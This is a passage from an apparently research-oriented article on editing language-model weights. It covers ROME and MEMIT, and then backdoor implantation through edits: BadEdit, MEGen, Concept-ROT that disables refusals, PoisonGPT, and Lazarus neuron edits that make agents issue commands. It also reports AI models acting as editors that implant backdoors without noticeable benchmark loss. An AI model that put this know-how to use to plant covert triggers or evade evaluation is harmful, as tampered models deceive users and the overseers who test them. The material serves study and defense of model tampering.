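In this case $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(4/3, -2/3)$ and the denominator is $4/3$, so the row vector in the edit becomes $(1, -0.5)$.

| Key | Output before the edit | After, with $C$ the identity | After, with the neurons correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
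| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 1.0) |

Both edits give $k_*$ the new value. The edit that accounts for the correlation shifts the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$, a common kind of key when the neurons are active together, by 0.2 instead of 0.6. However, it disturbs the output for $(0,1)$, which is now a less typical key. If ordinary keys follow this $C$, the average squared change in the output falls from 1 to 0.75. Accounting for the covariance moves side effects to inputs that are rarer in ordinary text, but it can't remove them.

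### How well single facts change

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. Each statement comes with paraphrases and with prompts about related subjects for which the original answer is still true. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one.

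| Model | Method | New answer preferred (%) | On paraphrases (%) | True answer preferred for related subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | the same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

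When one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was fine-tuned with no limit on the change to each weight, the model learned the new fact but also gave the new answer for most related subjects. Limiting the change protected the related subjects, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME did well on both paraphrases and related subjects, losing 2.7 points on related subjects in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

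Tests on unrelated facts can easily miss this damage. On a question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 percent on questions about randomly chosen unrelated facts both before and after ROME. The two-dimensional example shows why it is better to test related subjects, since their keys are more likely to overlap with the edited one.

Changing a fact also affects what the model writes about the subject. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. After an edit that attributed the racing game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, it described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and say it is hard to measure automatically. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited by ROME and by limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to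 rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

These edits also work in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Each edit links a particular key to a particular output, which is more like a reflex than a belief, and such a link is enough for a backdoor.

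### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. Let $K_1$ hold the new keys, let $R$ hold the gap for each of them, and let $C_0$ be the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight that the editor chooses. The change to a layer's matrix is

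$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value. MEMIT drops that constraint and minimizes the combined squared error on old and new pairs, a contrast that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out in detail. For a single new pair, the formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C_0^{-1} k_*)^\top}{1 + (C_0^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

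The only difference from ROME is the 1 in the denominator, which makes the edit fall short of its target. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the denominator is 2, so the key $(1,0)$ returns $(1, 0.5)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The size of $C_0$ now matters too, because a larger $C_0$ protects old associations more strongly and weakens the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, six in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers from the lowest up. The first edit closes one sixth of the gap between the current vector and the desired one, the second closes one fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. If every edit achieves its intended change, the layers contribute equally. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each edit because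 changing one layer changes the inputs to those above it.

Meng and colleagues spread the edit across layers because earlier work had found models more robust when the weights move less. If six layers are alike and each makes one sixth of the change, the norm of the whole edit is about 41 percent of what it would be in a single layer. But six times as many weights change, so whether spreading makes an edit smaller depends on the measure. The edit's rank in each layer can also be as high as the number of facts in the batch, up to the limit set by the matrix's dimensions.

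After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one 98.9 percent of the time, and 88.6 percent of the time on paraphrases. The score on related subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. In GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, the new answer was rated more likely 97.2 percent of the time. When Meng and colleagues instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, all three scores were about 50 percent, which is roughly chance level.

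ROME did well up to ten edits but began to degrade by 32. One likely reason is that its covariance describes ordinary text and not earlier edits, so the formula does not preserve them. But for small numbers of facts, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint. Accumulated edits can eventually make a model useless, but implanting one covert behavior does not require thousands of edits.

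### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that facts are located in the middle MLP layers. Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best to paraphrases when made in roughly the same layers where causal tracing found the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, editing a fact should work better at the layers where tracing locates it than at other layers.

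They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one separately at nine layers. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still changed them.

Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. But ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation is probably just the difference between that layer and the others. Still, they found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with scores for paraphrases and related subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with another way of localizing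 facts.

They also tried tasks that should favor tracing, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing did best on an artificial task that closely copied the tracing experiment. The edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, someone can change a fact by editing a layer other than the one where the model stores it.

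There is a good case that tracing was still useful. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and edits aimed at that token do work better on average. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, tracing a fact to one layer would be no reason to edit that layer over another middle layer. Their conjecture does not explain why edits to very early and late layers also change the model's answer to the chosen prompt, although they found that edits outside the middle layers carry over less well to other wordings.

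The experiments used short English prompts about simple facts, and neither model had more than 6 billion weights, so the result may not extend to other kinds of behavior. For covert edits, the result does show that someone can change a model's behavior without correctly understanding how the model produced it. It also makes ROME's success weaker evidence about where models store facts.

### Why a trigger is harder than a fact

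The name "Eiffel Tower" refers to the same thing in almost any text. The key at its last token mostly reflects the tower, so averaging it over a few random openings gives a usable $k_*$. A backdoor trigger, however, has to work in inputs on any topic. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at the trigger's position, so the same word can produce quite different keys in a film review and a news report. *BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) argues that no single key can represent the trigger in every context.

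In the two-dimensional example, suppose the trigger's key is $(1,0)$ in one review and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in another. The edit designed for $(1,0)$ adds the full gap in the first review but only 60 percent of it in the second, which may not be enough to change the answer. Adding the full gap in both reviews requires the row vector $(1, 0.5)$. However, this edit also adds half the gap for the key $(0,1)$, which the first edit did not affect, even though the trigger is absent.

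Real keys have thousands of entries instead of two, so there is much more room for a direction that all versions of the trigger share and ordinary inputs mostly lack. But broadening an edit so that it works on the trigger in more contexts still makes it more likely to affect ordinary inputs.

The change in output is also harder to produce. A fact edit replaces one known answer with another, while a backdoor in a review classifier has to override whatever evidence each review contains. The same review without the trigger must also keep its original classification.

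### BadEdit: a backdoor from fifteen examples

Li and colleagues deal with the varying key by using many keys for one behavior. They collect 15 examples of a task and make a second version of each that contains the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. Each triggered example supplies its own key and value, and a formula like MEMIT's fits all the pairs at once. A second term in the edit, computed from the clean versions and their correct answers, is meant to preserve the model's performance on the task.

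They tested the method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four tasks. The target behaviors were labeling film reviews "negative", labeling news articles "Sports", naming "Hungarian" as a person's mother tongue, and expressing a negative opinion about whatever topic came up in conversation. The results for the first three tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, were as follows.

| Model | Task | Attack success, before → after (%) | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, before → after (%) |
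|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Film reviews | 0.00 → 100.0 | 57.80 → 57.80 |
| GPT-2 XL | News articles | 0.08 → 99.95 | 51.88 → 52.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | Mother tongue | 0.09 → 99.84 | 42.41 → 41.82 |
| GPT-J | Film reviews | 0.00 → 100.0 | 64.22 → 64.33 |
| GPT-J | News articles | 0.00 → 100.0 | 61.48 → 62.53 |
| GPT-J | Mother tongue | 0.04 → 99.97 | 44.53 → 45.45 |

In conversation, the edited models gave the negative opinion in 96.4 and 96.9 percent of triggered cases. Their ordinary replies stayed close to those of the unedited models, with average similarity scores of 97.8 and 95.6 out of 100.

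Some of the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the edit preserves ordinary performance. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores 57.8 percent, and choosing between "positive" and "negative" at random would give about 50 percent, so the edit has little accuracy to damage. The test is more convincing when the prompt includes a few worked examples. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on ordinary reviews was then 86.12 percent before the edit and 86.08 percent after, and the backdoor still worked every time.

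Li and colleagues checked whether the film-review backdoor harmed the models' performance on other tasks by testing them on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. GPT-2 XL matched the expected answer exactly on 44.5 percent of questions before the edit and 44.3 percent afterward. GPT-J went from 55.6 to 55.5 percent. On a test of factual questions, neither model lost more than about 0.3 points.

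For comparison, they implanted the film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned reviews. This table shows how the result depended on the amount of data.

| Reviews available for fine-tuning | Attack success (%) | Relative loss on CoQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.65 | 24.94 |
| 150 | 89.49 | 27.06 |
| 1,500 | 97.37 | 26.31 |
| 67,349 | 99.37 | 29.00 |

With 15 reviews, fine-tuning produced a less reliable backdoor and cut the CoQA score from 44.5 to 33.4 percent. More data made the backdoor reliable but did not reduce the damage. The edit took two minutes, while fine-tuning on all the reviews took over two hours.

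Fifteen examples are very few for fine-tuning all 1.5 billion weights, and this version did nothing to preserve the model's other behavior. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a method that trains the model to keep its outputs close to those of a clean copy. With the full set of reviews, it reached 99.79 percent success on GPT-2 XL but left the CoQA score at 33.4 percent. On GPT-J, the CoQA score was higher, at 44.1 percent, but still more than 11 points below the unedited model's. These results favor the direct edit, although other forms of training, such as training only a small adapter, might do less damage.

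BadEdit needs little data and time, but it rewrites three matrices in each model. Together they hold about 31 million entries in GPT-2 XL and 200 million in GPT-J, or roughly 2 and 3 percent of all the weights. The change to each matrix also has a rank above one, because a trigger has many keys while a fact has one stable key. If each of the 15 triggered and 15 clean examples contributes one key, the rank is at most 30, which is still tiny for matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

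Some tasks needed even fewer examples, with ten enough for a working backdoor on film reviews and about fifteen on the mother-tongue task. In GPT-2 XL, the backdoor worked close to 100 percent of the time when the edit was made anywhere in a broad band of middle layers, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed whichever layer was edited. Hase and colleagues found that facts can also be edited at many layers, so neither kind of edit seems to depend on one particular place in the network.

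### False facts, instructions and whole subjects as triggers

A fact edit can serve as a covert behavior without any of this extra machinery. Mithril Security used ROME to plant the single falsehood in PoisonGPT, its tampered copy of GPT-J-6B. Any user who asks about the subject supplies the key, so nobody has to insert a trigger. The model's benchmark scores were normal, as one would expect, because the formula minimizes the disturbance to ordinary keys and few benchmark questions have a key close to the edited one.

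The demonstration relied as much on distributing the edited model as on the edit itself. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people can upload and download updated models without any check on what has changed, and they call for research on models that resist tampering. ROME's formula gives some reason for their concern, because it needs only a downloaded model, a sample of ordinary text and a few seconds of computation.

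*MEGen* (2024) extends backdoor editing from classification to models that generate text. It adapts the trigger to each task's instruction and uses a small batch of edits to tie that trigger to a fixed output. Its experiments with a chat version of Llama 2 cover film reviews and news articles, and the method also applies to finding names in a text. The trigger makes the model produce a whole sentence of the attacker's choosing instead of one wrong label. A user would notice an irrelevant sentence more easily than a misclassified review, so a more complex output is not necessarily more covert.

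*Concept-ROT* (Grimes et al., 2025) replaces the trigger word with a whole subject, such as computer science or ancient civilizations. In the key-value picture, the edit responds to something that many texts on the subject share, so no particular word has to appear. When the subject comes up, the edited models answer harmful questions that they would otherwise refuse. The variation that makes word triggers difficult is useful for this kind of backdoor, because it needs a key that stays similar across many different wordings.

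A subject has no sharp boundary, however. A question about the history of calculating machines might or might not count as computer science, so it is unclear whether a triggered response to it is leakage or the intended behavior. Ordinary users will also raise the subject by chance far more often than they would type a strange phrase. Backdoor edits often aim to switch off a safety-trained model's refusals, as DualEdit (2026) does.

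The BadEdit results come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are old models, and newer ones may be harder to edit. Wenjuan Li and colleagues report in their survey of fine-tuning security that weight-editing attacks that succeeded on earlier models are much less effective on modern open ones. But Liu and colleagues edited a single matrix of SmolLM3-3B, a recent model, and the edit worked on nearly every triggered review. The failures reported in the survey may therefore be due more to particular methods and settings than to modern models in general.

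## Edits to a few neurons or scattered weights

A dense rank-one edit changes nearly every entry of a matrix slightly. Another kind of edit rewrites a few neurons completely and leaves all other weights unchanged. The 6,144-weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B changed a single neuron in this way. One neuron can be enough because a neuron in current language models can be almost inactive on most text and strongly active on one particular input.

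### How a gated neuron stays silent

In a gated MLP layer, each neuron computes two scores from the incoming vector $h$. In slightly adapted notation from Zeng and colleagues, its activation is

$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vectors $g_n$ and $u_n$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and the activation scales its output vector $w_n$.

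The first score, $g_n \cdot h$, is the gate score. The silu function reduces large negative scores to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. For example, silu(−8) is about −0.003, while silu(4) is about 3.93. If the second score stays the same, the neuron adds more than a thousand times as much to the residual stream when the gate score is 4 as when it is −8.

Suppose a neuron's second score is always 2, and each unit of activation raises the model's score for the token "teal" by 1.5. Without the neuron, the model would give "teal" a probability of 0.1 percent. If we ignore the rescaling before the final prediction, the neuron has these effects.

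| Gate score | silu of the gate score | Activation | Change in the score for "teal" | Probability of "teal" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.099 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.538 | −0.807 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 3.523 | 5.285 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 7.856 | 11.784 | 99.2 |

The neuron has almost no effect at a gate score of −8 and makes "teal" almost certain at 4. Leakage arises because a near-copy of the trigger might produce a score of 2, and the model would then write "teal" about one time in six. A score just below zero also has an effect, since at −1 the neuron more than halves the probability of "teal".

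A rank-one edit to an output matrix adds no such gate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a key that overlapped the edited key by 60 percent received 60 percent of the change. A gated neuron can add almost nothing for an input that partly resembles the trigger, if that input's gate score is well below zero. In principle, a neuron edit can therefore separate a trigger from similar inputs more sharply than a rank-one edit can.

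Rewriting a neuron also removes whatever it used to contribute. Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if suppressing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Losing a dormant neuron does little harm, so the remaining side effects come mostly from the new weights.

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it can favor one particular token but cannot produce a sentence on its own. Zeng and colleagues use the working principle, supported by a theorem, that an output needs about as many neurons as it has tokens. Each token the model produces becomes part of the text it reads next, and the longer text activates the next neuron. A one-token label may need only one neuron, while a fixed six-token reply would need about six.

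### Earlier edits to image classifiers and word vectors

Researchers edited individual weights by hand in other neural networks before anyone tried it on large language models. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) implanted backdoors in image classifiers by changing weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining.

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, did something similar with text classifiers. They changed one word's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that word before the first layer. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, such an edit changes at most 4,096 weights, a third as many as rewriting one gated neuron.

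If the model uses the vector only for its input, the edit cannot affect text that lacks the word. However, the model receives the altered vector wherever the word appears, so the word may lose its original meaning in ordinary sentences. The input to a neuron in a later layer already reflects the surrounding text, so the neuron's response can depend on context.

### Seven neurons in an agent

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft studied agents, which are language models connected to a program that runs the commands in their output. A few tokens of an agent's output can have large consequences, because the effect of a command depends on the agent's permissions. The team's method, Lazarus, rewrites dormant neurons so that a trigger makes the model produce a short fixed command. In the main experiments, this was a harmless command that printed a fixed phrase.

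Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and six in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They fitted each edit twice, once with 23 examples and once with more than 2,000. If the residual stream in the Nemotron model is 4,096 numbers long, its seven edited gated neurons hold 86,016 weights, or about 0.001 percent of the model's 8 billion.

| Model | Neurons | Examples | Attack success (%) | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
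|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0.0024 |

In Nemotron, 23 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor, and only seven of them contained the trigger. More examples mainly reduced the side effects. In the larger Qwen model, the side effects were small from the start, and more examples made the backdoor more reliable, though it still failed about one time in six. A neuron count that works in one model may therefore not work as well in another. Size may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in other ways.

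The method also worked on Gemma-4-31B, a third open model. For each of the three models, Zeng and colleagues tested one trigger in the user's request and another in text that the agent came across while working. The backdoor could therefore depend on text that the user never typed.

None of the edited models produced the complete command on inputs without the trigger. One of these tests ran the edited Nemotron on 2,169 ordinary contexts. By the earlier calculation for a measured rate of zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent.

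Counting only complete commands also misses other kinds of change. One version of the seven-neuron Nemotron edit, calculated from a formula alone, had a KL divergence of 2.82 on ordinary inputs. Further adjustment of the same neurons reduced it to 0.0022. Both versions had zero measured leakage, so a model can pass this leakage test even though its ordinary predictions are very different. A divergence of 2.82 is too large for Pinsker's inequality to usefully limit the change in any token's probability.

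Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates on recorded sessions, checking whether the edited model predicted every token of the command at the right point. They acknowledge that this differs from counting how often a freely working agent issues the command. In a free session, the model's earlier outputs could differ from the recording, and the program running the agent might reject a command with a small formatting error.

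The edited Qwen models were also tested on ordinary tasks without the trigger, where they could work freely. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original model completed 41 of 88 tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, chance could easily explain a difference of four. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, average accuracy fell from 61.7 percent to 57.5 and 60.4 percent. On the 2026 problems, it fell by at most half a point. An evaluator who saw scores like these would not have much reason to suspect an edit, although the altered weights are often detectable by other means.

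### The same edit in a different agent

Agent programs expect commands in different formats, so an edit that produces a fixed sequence of tokens may result in a working command in one program but meaningless text in another.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether one edit could make Qwen3.6-27B adapt its output to the agent program. This time the command deleted a decoy folder. The examples used 15 formats, including those of two of the three agent programs tested. A response counted as successful only if the whole command was correct.

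| Agent program | Format among the examples? | Attack success (%) | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| terminus-2 | yes | 26.2 | 0.0003 |
| mini-swe-agent | yes | 74.8 | 0.0003 |
| swe-agent | no | 40.0 | 0.0173 |

The edit worked better in the unfamiliar format than in one of the two familiar ones. It therefore did more than replay a memorized string, presumably because the rest of the model still processed the formatting instructions. But its success rate was well below the near-perfect rates for a single fixed command in Nemotron.

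The side effects were also larger in the unfamiliar format, where the KL divergence was nearly 60 times higher than in the other two formats. The edited model again never produced the full command without the trigger. Someone who distributes an edited model cannot know which agent programs people will use it with, so users could experience larger side effects than the editor measured.

### Language models that edit weights

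According to Zeng and colleagues, the idea behind Lazarus came from Claude Code, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it found that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained to produce several tokens. The researchers then spent months developing and testing the method.

In November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. According to the summary in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), they define weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, working from a description in ordinary language and without gradient descent.

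In the MIT researchers' best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent, of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, raising its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says the original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After the edit, the share of unfinished answers in the mathematics test fell from 93 to 33.1 percent.

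Takehi and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck in this way. The best edit raised its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The Qwen edit therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026) reached the same view in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, where they attribute the gain to the end of the repetition. They also cite an outside critique in which the gain shrank sharply under other settings for picking the next token.

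Goworek and colleagues also replicated the claim that Astra can write a small network from scratch. In a single reply, without running any code, Astra wrote 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero, for a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models later translated the network into ordinary program code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested.

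Astra did much worse when Goworek and colleagues asked it to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 49.6 percent accuracy, compared with 82.0 percent for a method that compares each image with an average picture of each digit, and 96.7 percent for an ordinary trained network. Goworek and colleagues conclude that language models can turn a program they have designed into weights, but are much less able to write weights for tasks without a simple program.

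A backdoor that gives one answer when a trigger appears needs only a simple program, but implanting it in a finished model also requires working out how that model represents the trigger, and no one designed those representations. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra's abilities probably depend on training on earlier experiments by people. According to the article, the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

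### Five editors, three networks

Wang and colleagues tested whether five language models could implant a backdoor in a network by editing its weights, without running the network, computing gradients or seeing examples of the task. Each model received the network's weights and a written description of the desired behavior. Wang and colleagues tested the edited networks afterward and did not tell the models the results.

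Of the three target networks, one recognizes handwritten digits, one sorts small photographs into ten categories such as airplanes and ships, and the third is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 494 million weights that had been fine-tuned to classify news articles.

All five editors succeeded on the digit network, including GPT-6 Astra, which made the six-weight edit described earlier. The trigger was a white square in the lower right corner, where handwritten digits rarely have ink. Weights that connect to those pixels hardly matter on ordinary images, so an editor can probably change them with almost no effect on the network's normal accuracy. Language models have fewer weights like these, because every token goes through the same layers.

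The editors did less well on the other two networks. Before editing, the photograph classifier was 91.96 percent accurate and the news classifier 94.79 percent.

| Editor | Photographs: attack success (%) | Photographs: accuracy (%) | News: attack success (%) | News: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00 | 90.53 | 100.00 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.00 | 83.54 | 0.88 | 94.45 |
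| Kimi-V3 | 100.00 | 85.83 | 0.94 | 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100.00 | 69.47 | 3.45 | 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 0.99 | 94.75 |

Only Astra succeeded on all three networks. It changed 119,300 of the news classifier's weights, or 0.02 percent. The unedited classifier labeled 0.94 percent of the triggered articles as Sports, the attacker's chosen class. Compared with that baseline, three of the other editors had no real effect on the backdoor test, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only a slight one.

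Hy4's failed edit changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier, about 95 times as many as Astra's, yet the classifier behaved much like the original. Sol's failed edit changed 1.36 million, also with little effect. The edits by Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered the classifier's accuracy by 14 and 19 points without giving it a working backdoor. A developer who ran a routine test would notice a loss of that size.

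Astra also edited two other versions of the same language model, changing 352,228 weights in the one without any news training and 564,740 in one fine-tuned with an adapter. Both backdoors worked on every triggered article. The largest of the three successful edits changed nearly five times as many weights as the smallest, although the behavior, trigger and architecture were the same. The number of weights changed therefore depends on the copy of the model and how it was edited, as well as on what the behavior requires.

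The three edits had modest side effects. Accuracy rose from 72.70 to 73.40 percent in the version without news training and fell from 95.35 to 95.16 percent in the one fine-tuned with an adapter. Direct editing preserved slightly more accuracy than training on poisoned articles in both fine-tuned versions, but in the adapter version the edited classifier misfiled 0.48 percent of ordinary articles under Sports, compared with 0.38 percent for the poisoned one.

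These results give little evidence of how often a new request to an editor would succeed. Wang and colleagues compare only the edited networks they received, because they had no complete record of all attempts, including any that an editor refused or failed to finish. The news classifier also chose among four fixed labels, and the trigger word was always at the end of the article. A backdoor that produces several sentences, or responds to its trigger anywhere in a text, could be harder to implant.

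### Fewer changed weights can do more damage

The photograph classifier shows that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to side effects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four successful edits, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 91.96 to 69.47 percent. Astra changed 83,407 weights, nearly three times as many, but accuracy fell only to 90.53 percent.

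The false positive rate helps explain the difference. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier label any photograph with the trigger as an airplane. Before editing, the classifier mislabeled 1.11 percent of ordinary photographs of other things as airplanes. This rate rose to 1.76 percent after Astra's edit and to 24.41 percent after DeepSeek's.

Nine tenths of the test photographs show something other than an airplane, so the additional photographs wrongly labeled "airplane" after DeepSeek's edit make up about 21 percent of the test set, close to the 22.5 points of lost accuracy. The edit seems to have made the classifier more likely to label photographs "airplane" with or without the trigger. Its perfect success rate is therefore less impressive, because the edited classifier gives about a quarter of the photographs that label even without the trigger.

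When an edit changes more weights, some of the changes can cancel unwanted effects of the others. Garg and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why their classifiers sometimes recovered accuracy when each weight could change by a larger amount. Different editors made these two edits, so skill may matter more than the number of weights. Training on poisoned images changed almost all of the classifier's 11.18 million weights and left it with 90.67 percent accuracy, slightly above Astra's result, but the backdoor was less reliable, at 94.58 percent.

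### Eighteen sessions with feedback

Liu and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as their editor, the same model that failed on Wang and colleagues' news classifier, but they gave it more help. It received several hundred labeled reviews and could run the target model a limited number of times and revise its edit based on the results. It still had no training tools, editing formula or hint about where in the network to look.

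They ran 18 sessions, three for each combination of three small models and two sources of reviews, the film site IMDb and the business review site Yelp. Each time, the editor had to implant the review backdoor described earlier. An average session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74.

Every session produced an edit that passed a hidden check. On new reviews from the same site, the backdoors worked 99.21 percent of the time on average. On reviews from the other site, the average was 97.55 percent, but the results varied more. The three SmolLM3-3B edits made with Yelp reviews averaged 91.38 percent on IMDb with a standard deviation of 13.72 points, so at least one of them transferred much worse than the others.

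The editor reached these results by trial and error. Of its 436 calculations, 171 failed, and it revised its edit 3.8 times per session on average. In one SmolLM3-3B session, an early version flipped the classification of every positive review with the trigger but also misclassified a third of the negative reviews that ended with a near-copy of the trigger. A later attempt reversed the direction of the edit, and the backdoor stopped working. After further corrections, the final edit worked on every triggered positive review from both sites.

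The result was the dense SmolLM3-3B edit described earlier. In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on a low-rank change to an entire matrix. The remaining session produced the one-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B. That edit changed three sets of 2,048 weights so that the neuron was quiet on ordinary reviews and strongly active after the exact trigger.

The one-neuron edit worked on 99.80 percent of triggered positive IMDb reviews and 100 percent of triggered positive Yelp reviews. It raised the error rate on near-copies by at most 0.05 percentage points and did not change the model's results on ordinary reviews or school mathematics problems. A dense edit to the same Llama model, made with Yelp reviews, raised the error rate on one near-copy by 11 percentage points. The gate may explain much of this difference, since it can suppress a partial match that a rank-one change would pass on in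 proportion to the match's strength.

One successful session is weak evidence that neuron edits are generally cleaner. The editor could stop once its edit met set limits on errors and leakage, so one neuron might also have worked in the 17 cases where it made a dense edit. But a single neuron might be enough only when the desired output is one word.

The source of the reviews affected leakage more than it affected success. Edits made with IMDb reviews carried over well to Yelp, where the average worst leakage for each model ranged from 0.70 to 4.66 points. For edits made with Yelp reviews and tested on IMDb, it ranged from 8.75 to 10.50 points. Yelp reviews are shorter and more uniform, so an editing method that uses only these has less chance of finding other texts that the model processes like the trigger. Testing leakage on one narrow kind of text can therefore make an edit look more precise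 than it is.

The location of the edit also affected how large it had to be. In one Qwen3.5-0.8B session, the editor changed a middle layer, while all the other sessions ended with a change to the last layer. The middle-layer edit had a relative norm of 7.56 percent, compared with 0.91 to 2.74 percent for the other Qwen edits. It also did the most harm to mathematics, lowering the GSM8K score by 6.25 points. This is only one session, but it is another case in which an edit in a less suitable place had to be larger and had larger side effects.

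### How much feedback matters

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash barely affected the backdoor test in Wang and colleagues' news classifier, yet it succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' sessions. The tasks and target models differed, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the most obvious difference is that Liu and colleagues' editor could see examples and test its work. Its first attempts leaked badly, which could not have been detected without test results.

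Someone who can write to a checkpoint can usually run the model too, so Liu and colleagues' study probably has the more realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues' study is better evidence about what a language model can work out from the weights alone. Astra's success in that study suggests that the strongest models may need less feedback.

Results on harmless tasks also suggest that editing a language model is difficult when testing is limited. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights, with strict limits on running the networks. It scored each repair from 0 to 1, deducting points for damage to other abilities, large edits and heavy computation. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829 for writing small networks from scratch but only 0.404 for repairs.

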